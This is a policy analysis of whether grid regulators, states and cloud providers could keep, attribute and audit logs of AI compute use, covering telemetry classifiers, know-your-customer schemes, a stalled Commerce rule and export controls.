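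Section 215 offers a better argument, at least for short-term records of the biggest accounts, because those records would help investigators after a disturbance. NERC would still have to explain why batteries, limits on sudden swings and recordings at the transformer were not enough. It would also have to decide how far its authority extended down the chain from site operator to reseller. The site operator takes power from the high-voltage network, but it would be hard to argue that renting 2,000 accelerators makes the reseller a user of that network.

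The NAACP decision is the main obstacle to the rule that advocates of compute governance would want. Finding out who trains powerful models, or whether a hostile government is renting American chips, doesn't have much to do with supplying electricity reliably at a reasonable price, though it may be just as important as fair employment. FERC could act on effects on the grid or electricity bills, which would justify a far narrower rule.

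Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). FERC would therefore have to persuade judges that the Federal Power Act covers a data center's customer records. A proposal from the Secretary of Energy, like the one Chris Wright made on grid connections in 2025, would face the same test, because the law lets the Secretary propose only measures within FERC's existing jurisdiction.

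Making the logs voluntary would not be enough either. Offering a faster connection to sites that kept them would still be part of a tariff, and FERC would have to decide whether it unduly discriminated against everyone else. Suppose an aluminum smelter and a data center both agreed to cut their demand by the same amount at the same notice. The operator could defend asking the data center for extra security measures, because software can switch its load so quickly. The operator would find it harder to justify making the data center wait longer if it declined to identify its customers. FERC's finding in October that PJM's plan appeared discriminatory suggests that the risk of a similar finding would be real.

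Financial risk to other customers may be a grid regulator's best reason to ask about tenants. If the cloud provider left the hypothetical site, demand would fall by 90%, and the site operator might be unable to pay for the lines and substations the utility had built for it. A regulator protecting other customers from that cost could reasonably ask which tenants the project depended on and how long their leases ran. The answers would identify the cloud provider, and perhaps a few similar tenants at larger sites. The reseller's three-month rental would be too short to matter to the site's finances, so the inquiry would not extend to the reseller or the software firm.

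A federal rule on compute-use logs would therefore almost certainly need a new act of Congress. Congress could make the logs a condition of grid connection, but it could just as well require them from cloud providers, who hold the records.

### State rules on who the customer is

States have more freedom than FERC because their legislatures do not need to base a new rule on an old federal statute. A state commission has only the powers its legislature gave it, but the legislature can expand them. Several states have already used these powers to ask about large customers, and two have shown interest in foreign ownership.

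Florida has gone furthest on foreign customers. Its SB 484 forbids utilities from serving certain large customers with foreign links. The customer is the company that takes the electricity, so if an American site operator holds the account and a foreign company rents accelerators inside, the law's test applies to the operator rather than the foreign company. A foreign government that wanted to use chips in Florida would find it much easier to rent them than to build a data center and apply for power in its own name.

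Texas asks for more information from all large customers. Under SB 6, passed in 2025, a customer requesting 75 MW or more must describe its backup generators and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to change or withdraw this one. The generator description shows what the site could do in an emergency, and the disclosure of other requests helps planners discount speculative demand, but neither depends on how many tenants the site has.

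A separate Texas law, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021, restricts contracts that would give certain companies access to critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. It covers companies headquartered in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and those owned or controlled by citizens or companies of these countries. Since 2023, companies that register with ERCOT to take part in its market have had to attest that they comply. They must also report purchases of important grid equipment or services from companies the law covers. These duties apply to power producers, retailers, utilities and others that deal directly with ERCOT, so they would not normally apply to a data center that only buys electricity from a retailer.

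The state's utility commission and ERCOT want to extend that Act to large data centers. It applies to agreements that grant "direct or remote access to or control of" critical infrastructure. If legislators only added data centers to the Act's list of critical infrastructure, a contract to rent chips over the internet might count as remote access. On that reading, a cloud provider could not knowingly rent chips located in Texas to a Chinese company. On a narrower reading, the Act would cover only access to a site's power and cooling controls, and renting chips would remain lawful. The legislature should specify which reading it intends.

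Even under the broad reading, the Act would not require logging. It applies when a business knows that the other company has one of the listed links, so a cloud provider that had made no inquiries might not break it. A provider worried about liability would probably start checking its customers anyway, but the Act would not specify how much to check or how long to keep the results.

When Evergy, a utility that serves the Kansas City area, sought new terms for its largest customers in Missouri, the parties disagreed over what the utility should have to report about those customers. Such reports can help a commission judge whether large customers cover the cost of serving them, and they can continue for years, as a compute-use log would have to. But Evergy can report reliably only on companies that have accounts with it, and a data center's tenants generally do not.

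A state could go further and pass a law requiring site operators or cloud providers to log compute use. Such a law would face objections that don't apply to questions about backup generators. A company might claim that the law burdened interstate commerce, since the accelerators may be in Texas while the customer and the cloud provider are in other states. If the law singled out foreign users, the company might also argue that foreign policy belongs to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A company could make a similar argument about chips based on federal export controls.

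### Connection and reporting rules in Europe

Ireland shows that a regulator can attach continuing duties to a grid connection. Data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years new ones had great difficulty connecting around Dublin. In December 2025 the utilities regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. They must also meet 80% of their annual demand from new renewable sources in Ireland after an adjustment period, and report each year on their renewable energy and emissions. Operators can compile these reports without asking their tenants what computing they do.

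The European Union comes closer to measuring compute. Under a regulation adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report each year to a European database. Besides energy and water use, they report their server and storage capacity and the amount of data moving in and out. The threshold is a hundredth of the one NERC proposes, so the rule covers many sites that the American standards would not. It also applies to existing sites, not just those seeking a new grid connection.

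The EU collects these figures to judge how efficiently data centers use energy, which requires only annual totals for each site. The hypothetical site would report the combined capacity of all its servers, including the bank's. It would not report how many hours the servers had run for the reseller or who the reseller's customers were, and the public would see only aggregated figures. An energy regulator can evidently ask what computing equipment a site contains, but the need to judge energy efficiency would not justify asking for customers' names.

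## What can a data center record about the use of its compute?

Companies that rent out accelerators already keep most of what a compute-use log would need, because they have to bill customers, allocate machines and find faults. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on six interviews with cloud providers, held in late 2023 and early 2024, and on the privacy policies of several more. Providers commonly recorded customers' details, what hardware each customer rented and for how long, and the power use and network traffic of whole clusters. Some also collected readings from individual machines. Providers had generally designed their services so that they could not inspect customers' code or data. The paper concluded that a provider could still estimate how much compute a customer had used, and could probably tell whether a very large job was training a model or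 running a finished one (inference).

### The records that already exist

Billing records show which account held which machines and for how long. The cloud provider keeps them to get paid, and customers cannot easily alter them. They also show the most compute a customer could have used. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers already bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into a total number of operations. The software firm in the earlier example used 24,000 accelerator-hours. If each accelerator could do 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, the weekend's training took about 3.5 × 10^22 operations. That is about 1/3,000 of the 10^26 operations at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

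The 40% is a guess, and customers often leave rented chips nearly idle. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 GPUs at a university and found that half the jobs using a single GPU kept less than 5% of its processing units busy on average. Commercial customers presumably waste less. A rule that required records of compute actually used would also have to specify how to measure it. One common NVIDIA tool reports only whether a chip is doing any work, so a job on one of the chip's 108 processing units can register as 100% utilization.

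Account and login systems record who signed in, when, from which internet address and on what kind of device. The provider keeps this information to control access and detect fraud, but customers can fake much of it.

The job scheduler, the program that assigns waiting jobs to free machines, produces the closest thing to a ready-made log of compute use. On the US supercomputer Polaris, it records each job's user, project, submission and completion times, run time, queue and number of machines, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025). A second set of records lists the machines that ran each job. The cluster's operator needs all these records to share the machines among users. But a job may be only part of a training run. On two Meta clusters described in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*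 (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a job could last at most seven days, so somebody would have to add several jobs together to measure a training run that took several weeks.

Cloud providers often divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The software that manages them records whose virtual machine ran on which server, and when it started and stopped. Providers need this information to assign customers to servers and keep them separate, and an investigator could use it to trace a chip to a customer's account. The records do not show what the customer ran. Some AI clusters, including Meta's, run jobs directly on the servers, without virtual machines.

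Accelerator telemetry consists of readings from the chips, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. Server administrators can collect it, and they mostly use it to find faults and wasted capacity. On the supercomputer Perlmutter, administrators take readings every 10 seconds and users cannot change the rate, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs whose operators also monitor the scheduler and the operating system, because a GPU logs error codes only after it has stopped.

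A telemetry reading identifies a chip but not a customer. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) matched readings from 756 GPUs to jobs by comparing timestamps with the scheduler's list of which job held which GPU. They discarded readings they could not match reliably, which is reasonable in research, but a company under a logging duty would have to explain the gaps. The chip maker may receive telemetry too. NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software in December 2025, and the resulting service, NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on each server to send readings to the cloud.

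Network flow records show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Network operators keep them for billing, security and troubleshooting. Heavy traffic between machines suggests they are working on the same job. Traffic to another provider's machines could reveal that a customer had split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such a split would be hard to detect unless providers shared information, since each would see only its own part.

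### Who holds which records

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates providers' billing and technical records as "currently deployable" for oversight. The main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out companies that own their machines. Within a single building, the information a site operator can record depends on whether it sells floor space, whole machines, or access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The table assumes that the site operator itself provides the service in each row.

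| Arrangement | What the site operator can see | What only the tenant or customer can record |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own models at its own site | Jobs, staff accounts, chip telemetry, network traffic and power | Nothing, because there is no tenant |
| A tenant rents space for its own machines | Power supplied to the tenant's racks, cooling, door entries, and traffic volumes if the operator supplies the network link | Accounts, jobs, virtual machines, chip telemetry and the tenant's own customers |
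| A customer rents whole machines | The account, the machines it held and for how long, power, network traffic and often some chip telemetry | Individual jobs, who started them, and any customers further down the chain |
| A customer calls a model through an API | The account, the time, the model and the amount of text processed, and the text itself if the operator keeps it | The customer's own users and what they do with the answers |

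The sample compute-use log entry for the hypothetical 100 MW site assumed that the cloud provider ran the job scheduler. If the reseller rented whole machines and ran its own scheduler, the cloud provider would see less. Its billing system would show a single rental of 2,000 accelerators for three months. Its telemetry might show 500 of them becoming busy early on Saturday, but only the reseller would know that a software firm was using them.

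API customers share accelerators instead of reserving their own. The software that serves a model combines many customers' requests into a batch, so one chip may be working for dozens of customers in the same second. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large, identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs with the many small and often automated requests that arrive through APIs. In a log organized by accelerator, the company offering the API would always appear as the user. Tracking use by that company's customers would require a separate record, organized by account and amount of text processed.

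### Can telemetry show whether a customer is training a model?

Suppose a log shows that one account used 5,000 accelerators for a month. The customer might have trained a powerful new model or answered requests with an old one, and a government watching for new models would want to know which. During training, the chips repeatedly run the model on some data, calculate how to improve it, and update it, whereas answering requests, called inference, involves only running the model. Training's extra steps leave traces in power draw and memory use, and researchers have built classifiers, programs that sort jobs into types, to recognize them.

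The evidence in 2024 was thin. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier with 95% accuracy, but it distinguished between ten kinds of AI model, not between training and inference. They also warned that researchers had mostly tested such classifiers on jobs they had run themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

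Studies in 2026 tested the relevant distinction, between training and other work, and got much better results than earlier studies. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters on each chip once a second, without access to code or data. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, although no server had more than eight GPUs. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. Accuracy fell when they disguised training as other work, by an amount that depended on the disguise and on whether the classifier's training data had included it.

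A sensor outside the chip can do about as well. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, testing each disguise against a classifier that had been trained on the other three but not on that one. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to a fraction of the model with ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

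*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach. It recorded a GPU's supply current during idle time and inference, then flagged anything that didn't match. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. The test used only one GPU and a small model, and the method could fail if the reference recording left out some legitimate work or included hidden training. The method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that pace 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An investigator would have to combine the signals from chips working on the same job before the alarms became useful.

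The site operator's electricity meter might be enough to detect training if one job dominated the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. But the main job accounted for 90% of the simulated computing load, so the result does not extend to small jobs like the software firm's. The method has also not been tested on data from a real site.

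Simpler clues, such as the precision of the arithmetic, are less reliable for telling training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models at low precision, so low precision does not rule out training.

Telemetry is therefore good enough to help a provider decide which large customers to question, but not to permanently label every job. Heim and colleagues suggested asking customers to declare what they were doing and following up when a classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was uncertain. That is a sensible use of a classifier that is right about 98% of the time, provided the readings are genuine. Outsiders would need a way to check that they are.

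### How much data would a year of logs contain?

A year of job records from a cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators would fit on a phone. Two Meta clusters received an average of 7,200 jobs a day on 16,000 GPUs and 4,400 a day on 8,000. At similar rates, the provider would run about 50,000 jobs a day, or 18 million a year. If records averaged 1,000 bytes, a year of them would fill 18 gigabytes (GB).

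Recording ten different readings from every chip once a second would produce a million numbers a second. At eight bytes each, a year of readings would take up 252 terabytes (TB), about 14,000 times as much as the job records.

| What the provider keeps | Data from 100,000 accelerators in a year |
|---|---|
| One record per job | 18 GB |
| Ten hourly averages per chip | 70 GB |
| Ten readings per chip, once a second | 252 TB |
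| Ten readings per chip, ten times a second | 13,700 TB |

Data from real systems suggest these figures are about right. Lei and colleagues collected 162 GB from 756 GPUs in 31 days, which scales to about 252 TB a year for 100,000 accelerators. The last row comes from Sheinberg and colleagues, whose tool took readings every tenth of a second and stored 1.5 GB a day for each four-GPU server. It used less than 1% of one processor core, so even frequent measurement would hardly slow customers' work. Compression can greatly reduce the storage needed. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that the supercomputer Summit, with 27,756 GPUs, fitted a year of once-a-second readings into 8.5 TB. At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would need about 31 TB a year.

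At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 252 TB would cost about $60,000 a year, while renting out the accelerators at $2 an hour each could bring in $1.75 billion a year. A provider therefore could not credibly cite storage costs as a reason not to keep per-second readings. It could object that the readings would reveal far more about customers' work than the regulator needed and would be a tempting target for thieves.

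It is most practical for the provider to keep one record per job or rental, and hourly averages for each chip, for a full year. The averages would show whether a customer had used the accelerators it rented or left them idle. The provider could keep the detailed readings for a few weeks, in case of a grid disturbance or a dispute about a job. Any classifier would have to run before the provider deleted the detailed readings, because training repeats its cycle about once a second, which an hourly average would hide.

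API use is better logged as daily totals for each account than as individual requests. If each of 100,000 accelerators finished one request a second, logging every request would generate 8.6 billion records a day. Daily totals would require far fewer records and would still show which customers used the most compute.

### A minimal log entry

The reseller is best placed to log the software firm's compute use over the weekend. Even a short entry could contribute to all three purposes discussed so far: investigating grid disturbances, finding out who trains powerful models and detecting hostile foreign customers.

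| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Company making the entry | The reseller | All three, since investigators need to know whom to ask |
| Account | The software firm's account number | All three, once someone has verified the account holder |
| Site and machines | The site's name and a list of server numbers | Grid disturbances, by linking the job to a particular load |
| Start and end | Saturday 02:14 to Monday 02:14 | Grid disturbances, by comparison with the time of the event; powerful models, by showing how long training lasted |
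| Accelerators | 500, with the model of chip | Grid disturbances, by allowing an estimate of power; powerful models, by allowing a conversion to operations |
| Accelerator-hours | 24,000, less any interruptions | Powerful models, by adding up an account's jobs over time |
| For own use or a client | For a client | Foreign customers, by showing that the end user may be someone else |

The entry leaves out the kind of work because a classifier's mistake could stay on a customer's record for years. It also omits login addresses. These might help identify a foreign customer, but the provider already has them in its login system and could produce them if an investigator asked about a particular account.

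The cloud provider would make its own entry for the reseller's three-month rental, so the weekend's 24,000 accelerator-hours would appear in both companies' logs. A regulator that added the two logs together would count those hours twice. But if both companies used the same server numbers, an investigator could trace a group of machines to the reseller through the cloud provider's log, and then to the software firm through the reseller's log.

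## Can recorded use be traced to an identifiable person or organization?

A compute-use log identifies only an account. An investigator must connect that account to a legal entity (a person or a registered company) and the entity to its owners. If the customer resold the capacity, the investigator must also find the resale customer and then the end user. Each step is possible only if someone collected the relevant information and kept it.

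Control-system access logs are much easier to attribute than records of cloud use. The people who sign in to a site's power and cooling controls are mostly employees and vendors with credentials issued by the site operator, while a cloud customer may be a stranger to the provider. In 2021, commenters told the US Commerce Department that cloud providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

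### Following one rental to its end user

If the model that the software firm trained on 500 accelerators later caused harm and a government wanted to know whose it was, investigators would start with the cloud provider's log, which names only the reseller's account.

| Link | What would establish it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account to legal entity | The reseller matches the account to the software firm's company registration and payment details | The details are false, or someone else has taken over the account |
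| Legal entity to owners | The software firm names the people who own or control it | A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, conceals them |
| Customer to resale customer | The reseller tells investigators that the software firm held the 500 accelerators | The reseller kept no record, or never admitted to reselling |
| Resale customer to end user | The software firm names its client abroad | The firm withholds the name, or the client is acting for somebody else |

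A stolen account is the most misleading failure, because every record can be accurate and still identify the wrong party. Ownership can also be unclear even when everyone is honest. Commerce's 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25% of it. If four people each owned 24% of the software firm and a fifth owned 4%, nobody would reach 25%. Whether the firm had a beneficial owner would then depend on the meaning of "substantial control," which Commerce was still seeking comments on.

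Tracing resold compute depends on contracts. A cloud provider can require a reseller to identify its customers, but it cannot easily check the answers, and American investigators may have trouble getting records from a reseller abroad. A software firm has a commercial reason not to name its client.

If each of the four links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, investigators would reach the right end user about 66% of the time. They would probably do better with ordinary customers, who have little reason to lie, and much worse with someone who was hiding and could look for the weakest link.

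Identity records must also last as long as the use log. Commerce proposed keeping them for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. If the software firm closed its account right after its training run, the reseller could delete the firm's identity records two years later. A surviving use log would then contain an account number that nobody could trace.

### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

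Banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who their customers are and who owns them. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require companies that provide large amounts of compute to run similar checks.

Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and revising it regularly. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Few customers would be surprised, since an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with sales staff.

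A company would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also give the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of its beneficial owners. The provider would check these details against official registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

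Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include being on the Entity List (foreign organizations subject to US export restrictions), having unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models had needed. The government could then order the provider to cut the customer off. This arrangement is sensible because most customers' details would stay with a company they already do business with.

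Choosing the threshold is difficult. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer whose final run used 4 × 10^25 might be above or below the threshold, depending on how many experiments it ran first.

Customers could also split their use to stay under the threshold. Splitting it over time achieves little if the provider keeps a running total, but splitting it between providers is more effective. A customer who needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations could buy a third from each of three companies. Each company would record 40% of the threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning.

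Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict the information sharing needed to detect a customer who splits compute use among providers. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. This would catch a customer who used the same name everywhere, but not one who used a different shell company at each provider, unless the providers also compared owners.

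Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold, since training a leading model takes so much more compute than anything else. That would keep the scheme cheap but limit what it could detect. On the assumptions used earlier, the reseller's whole three-month rental comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the 10^26 threshold, so nobody in the example would face a check. The scheme could easily miss a foreign government that rents 2,000 chips, even if it identified the developers of the most powerful models.

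### The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to cyberattackers who rented American servers, used them briefly and moved on before officials could obtain any records. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI extended the planned checks to foreign resellers and added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce combined the two orders in a rule it proposed in January 2024.

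Under the proposal, providers would collect every new customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, but would have to verify the identities of foreign customers only. They could use documents or other methods, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check. Each provider would also report annually how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer's identity, which would give the government some evidence of whether the checks worked.

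Under the proposal, American resellers would have the same duties as other providers, and foreign resellers would need their own identity programs. A provider that received evidence that a foreign reseller was neglecting its program would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This approach is a useful model for a grid condition, which would also have to pass duties from one company to the next.

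Even so, the proposal would probably not have revealed the client in the example. If the software firm was American, the reseller would have recorded the firm's details without verifying them. The client abroad had no account and bought a trained model rather than computing capacity, so the reseller would have had no reason to ask about the client.

### Objections to the plan

One of the industry's objections to the proposal came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centers and web hosts. It argued that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. The objection is strong because a foreign customer can avoid verification just by claiming to be American, and Commerce itself asked whether the data it wanted would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. A compute-logging rule that covered all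 large customers would avoid the problem by treating Americans and foreigners alike, but it would require checking many more Americans.

The coalition also disputed Commerce's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a compliance software vendor, in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a single review. Commerce's estimate of the total annual cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, largely because the department did not know how many resellers the rule would cover.

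Checks are more affordable for large orders than for small ones. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the reseller's three-month rental costs about $8.7 million, so a $4,500 review would add 0.05%. The same review would add 9% to the software firm's $48,000 weekend, and even the fastest bank in the survey would have finished the review weeks after the training ended. For short rentals, resellers would need quick automated checks, which would presumably be easier to fool.

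Another complaint was that the proposal covered too much. Commerce's definition of cloud infrastructure included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and the coalition feared it could extend to blogging platforms. A rule about AI compute could avoid this by applying only to customers who rent more than a set number of accelerators.

The coalition's most serious objection was that the checks would not work. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American infrastructure. Some commenters had already told the Commerce Department that capable attackers would evade the checks. The department maintained that better records would help investigators, but conceded that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

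The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) favored programs that detect and deter abuse over identity checks, expecting them to be more effective. The proposal offered an exemption to providers that ran such programs. The Chamber may well be right about stopping attacks from rented servers, since an attack leaves signs that a provider can look for. But training a powerful model is usually lawful and may look the same whoever does it, so abuse detection is a poor substitute for knowing the customer.

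### Where the plan stands in late 2026

The proposal appears to have stalled. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no later step. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists the measure as unfinished in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the duties added for foreign resellers. The cyber emergency named in the title of the 2021 order continues until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). So Commerce could probably still finish the original part of the plan.

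Export controls have meanwhile dealt with part of the problem. Commerce advised in 2009 and 2014 that these controls did not cover cloud computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exception. It is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

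The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

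Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The accelerators in the earlier example would score 16,000 each if their operations were 16-bit. At that score, 750 of them would reach the threshold, so the reseller's 2,000 would exceed it and the software firm's 500 would not.

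Because this threshold measures capacity, a customer cannot avoid it by spreading a job over several months. Data centers networked to work as a unit also count together. But the rule targets overseas sites and probably does not cover chips that never leave the United States. The government therefore requires ownership checks for some foreign data centers but has not finished its plan to identify foreign customers of American providers.

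The export rules also show that the result of an ownership check depends on how ownership is defined. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance that exporters of advanced chips must find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes a different test, which extended restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Commerce suspended that test until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). A company 40% owned by a listed organization would pass the 50% test but might still deserve attention. Providers should therefore record who the owners are and how much they hold, because a record of only "passed" could not be checked against a new test.

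Export licenses can also require identity checks on a chip buyer's customers. In 2026 the US Commerce Department began case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips to China. Buyers must screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A grid regulator could copy this requirement, but it would have less leverage because exporters repeatedly need new licenses, while a data center may connect only once.

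### How well do identity checks work in banking?

Banks have decades of experience with identity checks, and their record is discouraging. Egan and Heim cite estimates that complying with financial crime rules cost institutions $40.7 billion in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seized or froze less than 1%, and probably around 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure is old, and it doesn't measure how often banks identify customers correctly or count any crime the checks may deter. But it gives no reason to expect that checks on compute customers would stop a determined adversary.

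Shell companies are a major obstacle to tracing recorded use to the people behind it. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. A cloud provider that checked the registration of a company set up this way would find it in order.

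Official ownership registers could help. Egan and Heim hoped that a US reporting requirement due to start in January 2024 would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company must still rely largely on what the company tells it.

Banks' compliance with reporting rules has depended heavily on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the main US reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Some split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Compute providers and their customers would probably behave similarly.

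Compute providers have some advantages over banks in checking customers. Banks handle enormous numbers of payments that each take moments, while a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. This gives the provider time to ask questions and cut off access if the answers are unsatisfactory. Splitting a training run between providers also usually makes it slower and more complicated, whereas a payment can be split at almost no cost. Compute providers also have far fewer customers to check, at least at the top end of the market.

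Other differences make customer checks harder for compute providers than for banks. Banks work within an international system that sets common standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information about suspicious customers, but compute providers have no comparable system. Money laundering is also a crime almost everywhere, so banks know reasonably well what to look for. A compute provider may have to judge a customer whose training run is legal and whose only suspicious feature is an unfamiliar owner. Switching off the chips also doesn't recover a model that the customer has already copied.

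### Large tenants and API users

Attribution is most reliable for the few tenants that take up much of a site. The site operator negotiates a lease with each one, checks that the tenant can pay, and often deals with the same managers for years. A regulator could require the lease to name the tenant's owners and forbid undisclosed subletting. The site operator could then compare the names in the log with a signed contract. Some owners might still be hidden, but there would be little doubt about which company to ask about the recorded use.

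Customers who rent whole machines fall in between. For orders the size of the reseller's, a thorough check costs little and can be done during sales negotiations. For smaller orders, providers would need to decide how much delay and expense a check could add to a short rental.

Attribution is weakest for people who send requests to a finished model through an API. A provider may have millions of accounts, many identified only by an email address and a payment card. At Commerce's figures of 20 minutes and $39 a check, verifying a million accounts would cost $39 million and occupy about 160 full-time staff for a year. Each check would cost about as much as a customer who spends $20 a month pays in two months. Heim and colleagues leave services that offer ready-made models outside their scheme for compute providers, although they think some of the same methods could help if governments wanted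 to regulate those services.

Verifying the account holder may not identify the user. The account may belong to a company whose chatbot serves many people, several employees may share one login, or the account holder may sell access to strangers.

A compute-use log could still identify the heaviest API customers. At $2 an accelerator-hour, using the equivalent of 750 accelerators continuously for a month would cost about $1.1 million. A customer spending that much probably already has a contract and an account manager, so the provider could verify its identity with little extra work. Verifying everyone else to the same standard would cost far more and would mostly identify people whose compute use was too small to matter.

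## Can outsiders check that the logs are true and complete?

A log of verified customers can be wrong because someone altered or deleted an entry, or because someone let a customer use accelerators without recording it. If the reseller in the earlier example recorded the software firm's 500 accelerators and later changed the number to 50, a cryptographic check could easily expose the change. But if the reseller had written 50 from the start, or nothing, the log would never have contained the true number, and an auditor could discover the missing use only from evidence outside the log, such as the electricity meter or the machines themselves.

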